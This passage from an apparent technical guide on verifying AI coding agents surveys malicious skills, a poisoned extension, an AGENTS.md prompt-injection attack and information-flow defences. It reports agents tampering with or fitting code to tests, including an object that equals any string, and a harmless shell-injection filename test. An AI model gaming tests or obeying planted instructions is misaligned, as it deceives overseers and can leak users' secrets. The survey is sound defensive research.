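The agent could also have avoided the problem by using the CSV parser in Python's standard library. Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark that would penalise agents for adding packages they don't need.

### Skills and MCP servers

A skill often contains scripts as well as written instructions, and the agent runs those scripts with whatever access it already has. Checking a skill therefore means reading both its text and its code, because an instruction to send a file somewhere can do as much harm as a script that sends it.

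Several teams have scanned public skill marketplaces. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for patterns that suggest a vulnerability. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched for suspicious patterns, ran the matching skills in containers with fake credentials, and reviewed those that misbehaved. *MalSkills* (2026) presents a scanner whose alarms researchers checked by hand. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, had language models read each skill and assess what it did in a sandbox.

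| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 skills, December 2025 | At least one vulnerability pattern | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills, January 2026 | Confirmed malicious behaviour | 157 (0.16%) |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 skills in seven registries | Malicious on manual review | 400 (0.27%) |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 listings, July–August 2026 | Rated suspicious or malicious by a model | 338 (5.4%) |

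The results differ by a factor of more than 100 mostly because the studies counted different things. A vulnerability pattern can result from an honest mistake. Pandey and colleagues' 5.4% is based on unconfirmed model ratings, and about a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools. The 157 cases are a minimum, because Liu and colleagues ran only the 4,287 skills that had matched a suspicious pattern, each for at most 60 seconds.

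Marketplaces' own checks miss some malicious skills. *MalSkills* found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that claimed to scan for them. *Context Matters* (2026) found that the share of skills classified as malicious varied substantially between scanners, so a single clean result is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Its method, which also examines the project a skill comes from, cost about $24 for 3,000 skills, so price is not much of an obstacle.

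A harmless skill can also give an agent dangerous abilities. Pandey and colleagues rated 1,621 listings as having high or critical exposure, based on what the skill could reach and do. Of these, 1,306 had no threat rating. A skill's author can list the tools it uses, but this only removes confirmation prompts for those tools and doesn't block others. Only 770 of 6,061 listings with readable metadata declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do. A reviewer therefore has to work out a skill's abilities from its files.

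Approval can also become outdated. In January 2026, the security firm SafeDep demonstrated a skill script that named a package without specifying an exact version. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* explains that an attacker could publish a malicious version of the package after the review, and the script would install it even though the skill's own files had not changed. Among the 2,871 listings that declared dependencies in Pandey and colleagues' sample, 99% did not specify an exact version for at least one of them. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing skills and added code to steal credentials later. Teams can reduce this risk by locking the versions of a skill and its dependencies and reviewing every change.

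MCP servers are harder to keep at a fixed version. The risks that Chen and colleagues list include server manifests that can change and tool descriptions that contain hidden instructions. If a server runs on the developer's machine, the team can lock its version like any other package. If an outside company runs it, the harness can store a hash of the approved tool descriptions and ask for a new review when they change. But the hash won't detect changes to the server's code that leave the descriptions the same.

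### Two attacks on coding agents

In October 2026, someone published a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Open VSX, a marketplace for code editor add-ons, that gave attackers a way into developers' machines. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) cites a notice from Cursor, whose editor relies on Open VSX. Cursor said that its marketplace offered the version for about 11 hours on October 29, that at most 5,000 users were affected, and that Anthropic had not developed it. With a one-day waiting period for new versions, this one would have been gone before developers could install it. A provenance check might also have exposed it, if the editor had required evidence that the extension came from Anthropic's own build.

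The other attack used a text file. Coding agents read instructions from files such as `AGENTS.md`, which developers normally write for their own projects. The security firm Forever Security found one on a customer's computer that contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to install a malicious npm package. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that a website can place such a file in the Downloads folder without the user's approval. In tests by the firm, which sells protection against such attacks, Codex followed the instructions in more than 90% of attempts when a user opened Codex in that folder. The tests mostly used a harmless substitute for the malware.

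A waiting period would not have stopped this package, because it belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed on npm for about two years. Advisory matching can catch it now that researchers have documented the campaign. For a package that is still unknown, the agent's harness would have to treat the file as untrusted or stop the installation.

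## Unit tests written to break the agent's code

Code can pass a static scan, use only safe packages and still do the wrong thing, so someone has to run it. A unit test calls a small piece of code with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. But tests can pass even when the code is wrong. In the contact-list example, they all passed only because the agent had edited the one that enforced the email rule.

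Adversarial unit tests are written to make code fail, whereas developers usually write tests to confirm that it works. Both kinds cover one function at a time, so they cannot show whether a whole sequence of tool calls was acceptable.

### Passing tests the agent can see

An agent that can open the test files can pass the tests without completing its task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes tampering with tests from fitting code to them. Tampering includes changing a test's expected output, its prepared data or the marker that makes the test program skip it. Fitting means writing code that recognises the test's inputs. For example, if a test imports `sample.csv` and expects three contacts, a function that returns three fixed contacts for any file with that name will pass the test but fail on any other upload.

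In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave agents tests that contradict the task to measure how often they take such shortcuts. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest-style programming problems, and had a model alter the tests in one of two ways. A one-off change replaces a single expected value, so a test that required f(2) to equal 4 now requires 5. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds the altered copy, so f(2) has to equal both 4 and 5. A solution that follows the task fails in both cases, so an agent can pass only by taking a shortcut.

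For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that the original fix or an empty change could pass, which left 349 tasks in each version. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit several times, but they were instructed to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 took a shortcut in 54% of cases, Claude Opus 4.1 in 50% and o3 in 49%. With one-off changes, GPT-5's rate was 76% on SWE-bench but only 2.9% on the smaller LiveCodeBench problems. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which left the test files untouched. In one case, a test expected the same error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrapped the error code in an object that counts as equal to any string, so both comparisons passed.

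Some agents took fewer shortcuts when they could hand a faulty task back to a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's shortcut rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Reading the transcripts afterwards was less effective. Two Claude models that checked SWE-bench transcripts caught between 42% and 65% of the shortcuts. In one case they missed, the agent had justified behaviour that contradicted the task as "backward compatibility".

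*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that inconsistent tests can lead an agent to repair a test and openly report it, which is hardly cheating. That is a fair objection to reading the rates as a measure of dishonesty. It matters less to an auditor who wants to know whether the code is right, because a pass doesn't show that in any of these cases.

Several newer sources report on 2026 models in related situations. *Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's own tests of Claude models on impossible coding problems. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks models to rebuild programs from scratch, and in one experiment gave them internet access but told them not to cheat. In the software tasks of *CheatBench*, the project's version history contained the reference fix, and looking for it counted as cheating.

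| Source | Situation | Share of tasks or runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Tests contradict the task or each other | GPT-5 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 50%, o3 49% (conflicting SWE-bench tasks) |
| *Reward Hacking* | Impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6 45.0%, Claude Mythos Preview 37.5% |
| *ProgramBench* | Internet access during a rebuild | Claude Sonnet 4.6 36%, Claude Opus 4.6 21%, GPT-5 mini 1% |
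| Phan and colleagues | Reference fix within reach | Kimi K3 53%, Muse Spark 1.3 50%, Grok 4.7 15%, Claude Fable 5.1 10%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 5%, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol 0% |

The rows measure different things, so they don't form a trend. An explicit warning lowered the rate on impossible problems to 20.0% for Mythos Preview but only to 37.5% for Opus 4.6. The zeros in the last row are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of shortcut. GPT-6 Sol never looked for the reference fix, yet its cheating score averaged 72% across all ten of Phan and colleagues' categories.

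Shortcuts can also make a test result nearly meaningless. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, estimates the length of software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

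### Ways to make the code fail

Boundary tests use inputs at the edge of what the code should accept. For the CSV import, these could be an empty file, a file with only a header row, or a name that contains a comma. Other tests use malformed inputs that the code should not accept, such as a file with a missing column or an unclosed quotation mark. A file already in UTF-8 is also worth testing, because `import_contacts` assumes an older encoding and would garble accented letters by converting them again.

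A hostile input is one that an attacker might choose. The function passes the filename to a shell, so a test can hide a harmless command in the name:

```python
def test_filename_is_not_a_command():
    name = "a.csv; touch hacked"
    write_csv(name, [("Ann", "ann@example.org")])
    import_contacts(name)
    assert not os.path.exists("hacked")
```

The helper `write_csv` creates a file with that name and one contact in it. If the shell runs the second part, `touch` creates a file called `hacked` and the test fails. Static analysis had already reported this path as a possible flaw, and the test confirms that an attacker can use it.

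Tests like these require someone to think of each input. In property-based testing, a person or a model writes down a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a program generates the inputs. The method goes back to QuickCheck, a tool for the Haskell language that Claessen and Hughes presented in 2000. With Hypothesis, a Python library for the same purpose, the club's email rule looks like this:

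```python
text = st.text(st.characters(max_codepoint=255))

@given(st.lists(st.tuples(text, text)))
def test_every_contact_has_an_email(rows):
    clear_contacts()
    write_csv("upload.csv", rows)
    import_contacts("upload.csv")
    assert all(c.email.strip() for c in load_contacts())
```

Hypothesis generates lists of names and email addresses, including empty ones, and the test fails if the service stores a contact with a blank address. The test assumes the function skips rows it refuses. A function that imported nothing would also pass, so the developer needs another property that requires the function to import every valid row.

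Models can write such tests for large programs. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, ran two LLM-based test writers on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Of these, 44 were duplicates of reports that others had filed after the models' training data ended. Maintainers confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. An unconfirmed report may still be correct, but someone has to read it either way.

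A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of inputs, often made by altering valid ones at random, and reports crashes and hangs. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and vary it again. They need no expected results, so they are easy to set up, but a fuzzer alone would miss a contact without an email address because it doesn't crash anything. In Naziri and colleagues' comparison, specialised fuzzers reached more of the code in compilers and in the database PostgreSQL than one of the model-based writers did, but less in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining mature fuzzers with properties that models write, so that the fuzzer supplies the inputs and the properties detect wrong results.

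Metamorphic tests check how two outputs should relate, so they can be used even when nobody knows the correct output for a given input. For example, shuffling the rows of a CSV file should not change the set of contacts the function returns, provided that no two rows describe the same person. If the set changes, the function has a fault.

Differential tests run two implementations on the same input and compare the results. For example, the CSV package from the public registry could run alongside the parser in Python's standard library. A disagreement means at least one of them is wrong or the format is ambiguous, but the tests miss any fault the two share. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) applies this method to agents' work with PatchDiff, a tool that generates tests that give different results on the agent's fix and the developers' own. Most new features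 have no second implementation to compare against, but when an agent is only meant to tidy up code, the old version can serve as one.

These tests are harder to cheat if the agent can't see them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared visible and hidden tests on 30 large programming tasks, from a parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked individual features, such as joining or grouping tables in a database. The hidden tests combined several features, as the written task required. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden ones was 43 to 48 percentage points lower.

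Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving its purpose. Some of the gap may be ordinary failure to make the parts of a large program work together. Other cases are more clearly reward hacking, such as a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. The gap also tended to grow with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

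In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests nearly eliminated shortcuts, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks, probably because they had less information about what the code should do. Making the tests read-only preserved the agents' performance on ordinary tasks and prevented tampering, though agents could still fit their code to the tests.

Hidden tests can also be weak. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit in which three models tried to pass 1,860 command-line tasks without solving them. They succeeded on 409 (22%), even though they couldn't read the checking code. The researchers had asked the models to cheat, so the result measures how weak the checks were, not how often agents would cheat unprompted.

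### Testing the tests with mutants

A team can estimate how good its tests are with mutation testing, which makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. Each changed copy is called a mutant, and a test that fails on it is said to kill it. Suppose the import refuses names longer than 100 characters, and a mutant refuses names of 100 characters or longer. Only a test with a name of exactly 100 characters can kill that mutant.

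Some changes don't affect what the program does. If a loop counts up from zero in steps of one, "stop when the counter reaches 10" and "stop when the counter is at least 10" are equivalent. No test can kill such a mutant, so the score leaves it out:

mutation score = killed mutants / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

If 5 of 50 mutants are equivalent and the tests kill 36 of the others, the score is 36 / 45 = 80%. Each of the nine survivors points to behaviour that no test checks. The score depends on identifying the equivalent mutants, which no program can do reliably in every case. If three of the nine survivors were also equivalent, the true score would be 36 / 42, or about 86%.

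The agent may also have left out a necessary check despite a high score, because a missing check has no code to mutate. A high score doesn't mean that the tests require the right behaviour either. In the CSV example, the edited test might even raise the score, since it would kill a mutant that refused contacts without an email address.

Still, mutants reveal weaknesses that coverage misses. Coverage is the share of the code that the tests run, and a test can run a line without checking its result. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write new tests for SWE-bench Verified, 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had checked by hand. The initial tests exposed at least one wrong fix in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised this to 198, and adding tests against mutants, which were plausible but wrong versions of the correct fix, raised it to 251.

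### What zero failures prove

If a property-based test tries 300 independent random inputs and the code fails on a share *p* of such inputs, the chance that none fails is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, that is 4.9%, so after a clean run the tester can rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. For *n* inputs, this limit is roughly 3/*n*. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, which gives a limit of about 3%.

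Testing 300 inputs would almost certainly miss a fault that only one input in a million triggers. The chance of finding it is 0.03%, and a tester would need about three million inputs to raise that chance to 95%.

The limit applies only to the inputs that the generator produces, in the proportions it produces them. The email test above always names its file `upload.csv`, so no number of runs would reveal that a filename can contain a command. An attacker doesn't choose filenames at random. Generators such as Hypothesis are designed to try awkward values, which helps to find faults but means that the 1% doesn't translate into a failure rate for the files that club members upload.

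### Tests that accept wrong code or reject correct code

Many researchers have examined SWE-bench, so it is a good place to see how often developers' tests go wrong. For each issue, the benchmark applies the agent's fix and runs the test files that the project's developers changed for their own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* points out that these files may not cover everything an agent's fix can affect.

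Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 fixes from the 30 top-ranked agents at the end of 2025, all of which had passed the original tests. Their stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), and the leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. In one task, agents had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. Twenty-five fixes passed the original test, which used a text password, but failed when the password was a number.

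Stronger tests can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues inspected the tests they had added and found that, in 53 of the 500 tasks, new tests required details of the developers' own fix that a correct solution doesn't need. They corrected or removed those tests before producing the figures above. They report this as a false-rejection rate of 10.6%, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the rate counts tasks with a bad test, not correct fixes that were rejected. With those 53 tasks excluded, the stronger tests still rejected 1,683 fixes, so the main finding doesn't depend on the corrections.

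OpenAI looked for the opposite error in the original tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the task description in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a specific implementation. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentioned, so a correct solution with any other name failed.
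- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functionality. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The audit covered tasks that a strong model often failed, and flawed tests are one reason for failing. The 59.4% therefore doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, although a report by The Decoder suggested it did. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 tasks that weren't audited may include more flawed ones.

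Overly strict tests can reward a model for remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the task didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the option from Django's release notes. OpenAI now recommends a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found less evidence of memorised solutions. But SWE-bench Pro's tests also accept some wrong code. On a sample of 150 of its tasks, Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered agents' scores by an average of 16.46 percentage points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

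A failed test is therefore a reason to check both the code and the test. Otherwise, an agent told to make every test pass may change correct code to fit a faulty test.

### Who writes the tests and who may change them

The agent that wrote the code is a poor choice to write its tests, though a convenient one. If it works from the mistaken assumption that contacts don't need an email address, it will probably write code that accepts contacts without one and a test that expects the same behavior. Asking it for more tests won't help much, because they are likely to rest on the same assumption. A model that reads the finished code before writing tests can make a similar mistake by treating whatever the code does as correct.

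A different model may find bugs that the first one misses. *PBT-Bench* (2026) hid bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked agents to find them by writing property-based tests from the documentation. Sixteen combinations of model and prompt together reliably found 99.5% of the bugs, 12.7 percentage points more than the best single combination. The models were testing other people's libraries, so the result is only indirect evidence about agents that test their own code. It also doesn't show that two models fail independently, which matters when a team combines several checks.

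A person can reasonably state the few rules that matter most, such as the email requirement, and have another model turn them into properties and hostile inputs without seeing the new code. The agent can still write ordinary tests as it works, but it should not have access to some of the independent tests, even through the project's version history.

Changes to existing tests need separate review, because a test may be the only place where a project has written down a rule. In the CSV example, only a test recorded the email requirement, which issue 42 doesn't mention. The agent's edit to that test would be easy to mistake for routine maintenance among the other changes in the pull request. A reviewer who saw it separately could ask whether anyone had decided to drop the requirement.

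The rule has to cover everything that can change a test's outcome, including prepared data, stored expected outputs, skip markers and the settings that select which tests run. A team can require a named person's approval for changes to these files and run the original tests on the new code. If an original test fails, the agent or the developer has to explain why it no longer applies. For example, a new feature can legitimately change what the program should do. The rule would not have exposed GPT-5's object that equals any string, because that shortcut was in the program itself. To catch it, someone would have to read the code or run a test the agent had not seen.

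## Checking sequences of tool calls

Tests of the delivered code don't cover what the agent did with its tools while writing it. In step 6 of the contact-list example, the agent posts a comment on issue 42 through MCP. Suppose it had earlier opened the service's settings file, which contains the database password, and quoted the file in its comment. The agent is allowed to read project files and post comments, so a check on either call alone would find nothing wrong. Together, the calls would give the password to everyone who can read the issue tracker.

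The order of the calls matters too. If the agent had posted its comment before opening the file, it would have disclosed nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes ordinary access control as a gate that allows or denies access to a resource. This case requires information-flow control, which follows data from one step to the next.

### Instructions hidden in data

An agent could publish the password by mistake, or an attacker could make it do so by prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it should have treated only as data. For example, the attacker could add an instruction to issue 42 for the agent to include its settings in the comment.

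The agent needs issue 42 because it describes the file format the agent has to support. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bystanders, whose text the agent only happens to read, from participants, whose text the task depends on. Any attempt by a bystander to redirect the agent is an attack. A participant may influence only some things. For example, a job applicant may describe their qualifications but may not tell the agent to hire them. Likewise, the author of issue 42 may say which columns the file has, but not which of the project's files the agent should publish.

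Developers can filter out such instructions or train a model to resist them, but neither method is guaranteed to work. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma et al., 2026) cites earlier work that bypassed more than a dozen such defences. Sequence checks limit what the agent can do if an attacker fools the model.

### Labelling data during a run

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies taint tracking, which static analysers use on source code, to a running agent. Each piece of data has two labels, one showing whether its origin is trusted and the other showing who may read it.

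1. When a tool returns data, the harness labels it. Issue 42 comes from an outside user, so it is untrusted, and anyone may read it. The settings file is trusted, but only the developers may read it.
2. When the model writes something, the harness combines the labels of everything the model had in its context. The result is trusted only if every input was trusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Ann, Bob and Cem may read one document and Bob, Cem and Dee another, only Bob and Cem may read a text based on both.
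3. Before a tool call runs, the harness compares the labels with the destination.

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | Yes | Everyone |
| Issue 42 | No | Everyone |
| Settings file | Yes | Developers |
| The agent's comment, written after reading all three | No | Developers |

Costa and colleagues describe two rules for step 3. The confidentiality rule allows a call to send data only if everyone at the destination may read it. It blocks the comment because only developers may read the comment and the tracker is open to everyone. The rule works whether an attacker tricked the agent or the agent made a mistake.

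The confidentiality rule does not stop an injected instruction from closing an issue or deleting a file, because neither action discloses anything. The integrity rule covers those cases by allowing a consequential action only if everything that led to it was trusted. But it would also block an honest comment that the import is ready, because the agent has read issue 42. Kolluri and colleagues therefore allow a call that sends data if it satisfies either rule, so the agent can post the comment as long as it has read nothing private.

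### A rule as a state machine

Some rules are easier to write in terms of what has already happened. Take the rule that an agent must not send anything outside the team after reading a secret, unless a reviewer has cleared the content. A small state machine with three states can enforce it:

- Open: the agent has read no secret, so the harness allows external messages. Reading a secret changes the state to closed.
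- Closed: the harness refuses external messages. If a reviewer clears a particular message, the state changes to cleared.
- Cleared: the harness allows that exact message once and then returns to closed. It refuses any other message.

In the contact-list example, a run might look like this:

| Step | Event | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads issue 42 | Open | Allow | Open |
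| 2 | It reads the settings file | Open | Allow | Closed |
| 3 | It tries to post a comment quoting the file | Closed | Refuse | Closed |
| 4 | It asks to post "CSV import is ready", and a reviewer clears this text | Closed | Clear | Cleared |
| 5 | It posts the cleared comment | Cleared | Allow | Closed |

Returning to closed after step 5 prevents one clearance from covering later messages. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle in a system that combines data labels with rules about earlier calls. An approval applies to one exact call and leaves the labels unchanged.

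The rule depends on a correct list of secrets and external destinations. If the repository is public, the pull request description in step 7 of the original run is also an external message.

A tool can also read and send data in one call, as in Kravchenko and colleagues' example of an office tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it. A check of the state before the call would find that sending was still permitted and allow the email. APPA instead uses a declaration of what the tool reads to work out in advance which labels the call would produce, then checks again when the actual result arrives. A coding agent's shell is harder to declare, because one command can read almost any file and contact any server that the sandbox permits. For shell commands, limits on network access are probably more dependable than a rule about the order of calls.

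### Why cautious labels spread

In ordinary code, an analyser can often tell which inputs affect a result. But in *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out that any part of a language model's input may influence any part of its output. A cautious harness therefore has to apply every label in the model's context to everything the model writes. Once the agent has read issue 42, all its later edits and commands count as untrusted, even those unrelated to the issue. Researchers call this spread label creep.

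Costa and colleagues measured this drawback on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacker goals. They ran GPT-4o as an ordinary agent, with labels and rules added, and in their own system, FIDES, which tries to limit label creep.

| | Ordinary agent | With labels and rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace tasks completed | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
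| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |
| Successful injections | 152 | 0 | 0 |

The rules stopped every attack counted but halved the average completion rate. Travel's completion rate was the exception because the rules let many of its tools run on untrusted input. The injection counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored by the benchmark. Some of these attacks changed the text of a message without affecting the agent's actions. The rules permit such changes, so a zero in the last row does not mean that an attacker had no influence on the agent's output.

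Labels also spread between agents. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents without a language model and measured the share of tool calls that handled sensitive data or ran after the agent had been exposed to it. With 5 agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, sending everything through a central coordinator raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links, because the coordinator picks up the labels of everything it passes on. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement eliminated it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a controlled way to remove labels.

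### Keeping untrusted text out of the planner's context

Several systems split the work between two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. A planning model chooses the tool calls without reading untrusted text, which is left to a quarantined model that cannot call tools. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the planning model writes a program that passes data between tools, without reading the data itself. According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return. That protects the plan but rules out tasks where the next step depends on those results.

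FIDES is more flexible. When a result would add a restriction to the planner's context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or ask the quarantined model about it. It can also limit the answer to a fixed form. For example, it could ask whether issue 42 mentions a header row and accept only yes or no, so an attacker could at most flip the answer. If the planner needs the full text, it can open the variable, but the restriction then applies to its context.

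This design accounts for most of the improvement in the table, though the tests did not use the restricted answers. The gain also depends on the model. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1 and 41% with GPT-4o. Many of the remaining failures were intended. In the banking tasks, for instance, the agent often had to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids.

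Coding agents have a similar problem, because an agent can't implement issue 42 without acting on its text. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that lets the agent ask a person to mark a piece of data as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the person can check the email once instead of approving ten calls. In the CSV example, the developer could read issue 42 before the agent starts work, but the agent would treat any hidden instruction the developer overlooked as trusted.

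Prudentia also gives the planner the labels and rules so that it can avoid steps that would need approval. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human involvement, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this last agent is the fair baseline because many products ask for approval before such actions, whereas earlier studies compared protected agents working alone with unprotected agents that could act freely. The argument is convincing for teams that require approval, but a team that lets its agents run unattended would still complete fewer tasks with protection than without it.

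Another approach is to measure which parts of the context influenced an output. GIF, a method by Štorek and colleagues, estimates how much a small change to a passage's internal representation would shift the model's output. In one example, a job application contained a planted instruction to hire the applicant at a high salary. GIF attributed 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to that instruction and 27 bits to the employer's hiring criteria. Such estimates could help avoid restricting harmless text. However, the mathematical guarantee covers only small changes around a given prompt, so a low-scoring passage may still have affected the output.

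*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that the guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES cover only the data flows that the systems track. For example, suppose a program sets a public value to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a password starts with A. If the password starts with another letter, the line that changes the value doesn't run, so CaMeL never labels the value as dependent on the password. But anyone who reads "no" learns that the password doesn't start with A. FIDES also lets some information leak through which tools are called and in what order.

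### Results with 2026 models

AgentDojo is now a weak test of defences. Kravchenko and colleagues left it out of their evaluation because, by their account, leading models already resist its standard attacks without protection. They used two other benchmarks:

- AgentThreatBench has 24 tasks that cover poisoned memory, hijacked goals and stolen data.
- Bench-Corp, which the team assembled itself, has 20 longer office scenarios, with requirements such as getting two approvals or sending a document only once.

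Both measure how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed, by checking what changed in files, stored data and messages. The team tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. In half the runs, the prompt encouraged the agent to follow instructions it found in data. The ranges below cover the three models. FIDES here means the team's own setup of its labels and rules, without hidden variables.

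| Benchmark and prompt | APPA: tasks completed | APPA: attacks | FIDES: tasks completed | FIDES: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench, standard | 64.2–75.8% | 0% | 55.8–72.5% | 0–0.8% |
| AgentThreatBench, encouraging | 69.2–76.7% | 0% | 60.8–74.2% | 25.0–30.8% |
| Bench-Corp, standard | 87–90% | 0% | 41–42% | 30–34% |
| Bench-Corp, encouraging | 89–91% | 0% | 36–45% | 26–35% |

APPA limits label creep by having a temporary copy of the agent read risky content. After reading a public issue, for example, the copy might return only a ticket number, a severity level and a component name from a fixed list. APPA then discards the copy's conversation. When APPA blocks a call, it also lists what would make the call acceptable, such as a missing approval. GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 35.0% of the Bench-Corp tasks without these lists and 56.5% without temporary copies. No attack succeeded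 when either feature was removed, so the two features mainly help the agent finish its work.

The comparison with FIDES partly reflects a difference in rules, because the FIDES setup had no rules about exact recipients, the order of steps or sending only once, all of which Bench-Corp tests. Stricter rules can also reduce the number of tasks completed. On the memory tasks with the standard prompt, APPA completed 71 of 150 runs, while FIDES completed all 150. But with an encouraging prompt, 103 of 150 attacks got past the same FIDES rules.

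APPA recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 runs. If the runs were independent, the attack success rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But the runs reuse only 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence than 1,320 independent runs would be.

*MetaPI* gives reason for caution about defences in general. It turns existing benchmarks of ordinary work, including the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, into injection tests. It first records a normal run and uses a model to identify text that an outsider could control. It then chooses a goal beyond the outsider's authority, searches for wording that works against the particular agent and defence, and repeats the run with that wording inserted. Where possible, it uses a fixed rule to judge whether the attack succeeded, such as whether the agent made a certain call.

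Wang, Xiang and colleagues found that no defence they tested had both strong security and a high rate of completed tasks. The defences they name include CaMeL but not APPA, so the finding doesn't directly contradict APPA's results. Still, APPA's scores of zero would be more convincing if they held up against attacks tailored to it.

Some *MetaPI* attacks add a new action, while others alter one the agent was already going to take, such as by changing the amount of a payment request. A rule about the order of calls would miss a changed amount, because the sequence is the same as in a run without an attack. To catch it, the harness has to label each argument separately. FIDES can do this, so it can require the recipient of a message to come from a trusted source while allowing untrusted text in the message itself.

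### Testing a team's own setup

A team can test its own agent with fake secrets and a server it controls. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) uses this method and measures attack success from the server's request logs, so no model has to judge the outcome. To test for planted instructions, the tester adds one to a harmless issue and checks whether the fake secret reaches the server. The tester should also run the same task without the instruction, because a harness that blocks everything would pass the security test.

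Changed tool descriptions need a separate test because FIDES and Prudentia treat tool descriptions as trusted and don't protect against malicious ones. The tester can approve an MCP server, change one of its tool descriptions and check whether the harness prompts for a new review. *COPEX* (2026) compares how different models respond to attacks through four parts of an MCP setup while keeping the rest of the agent the same. This helps show how much of the resistance to attacks comes from the model.

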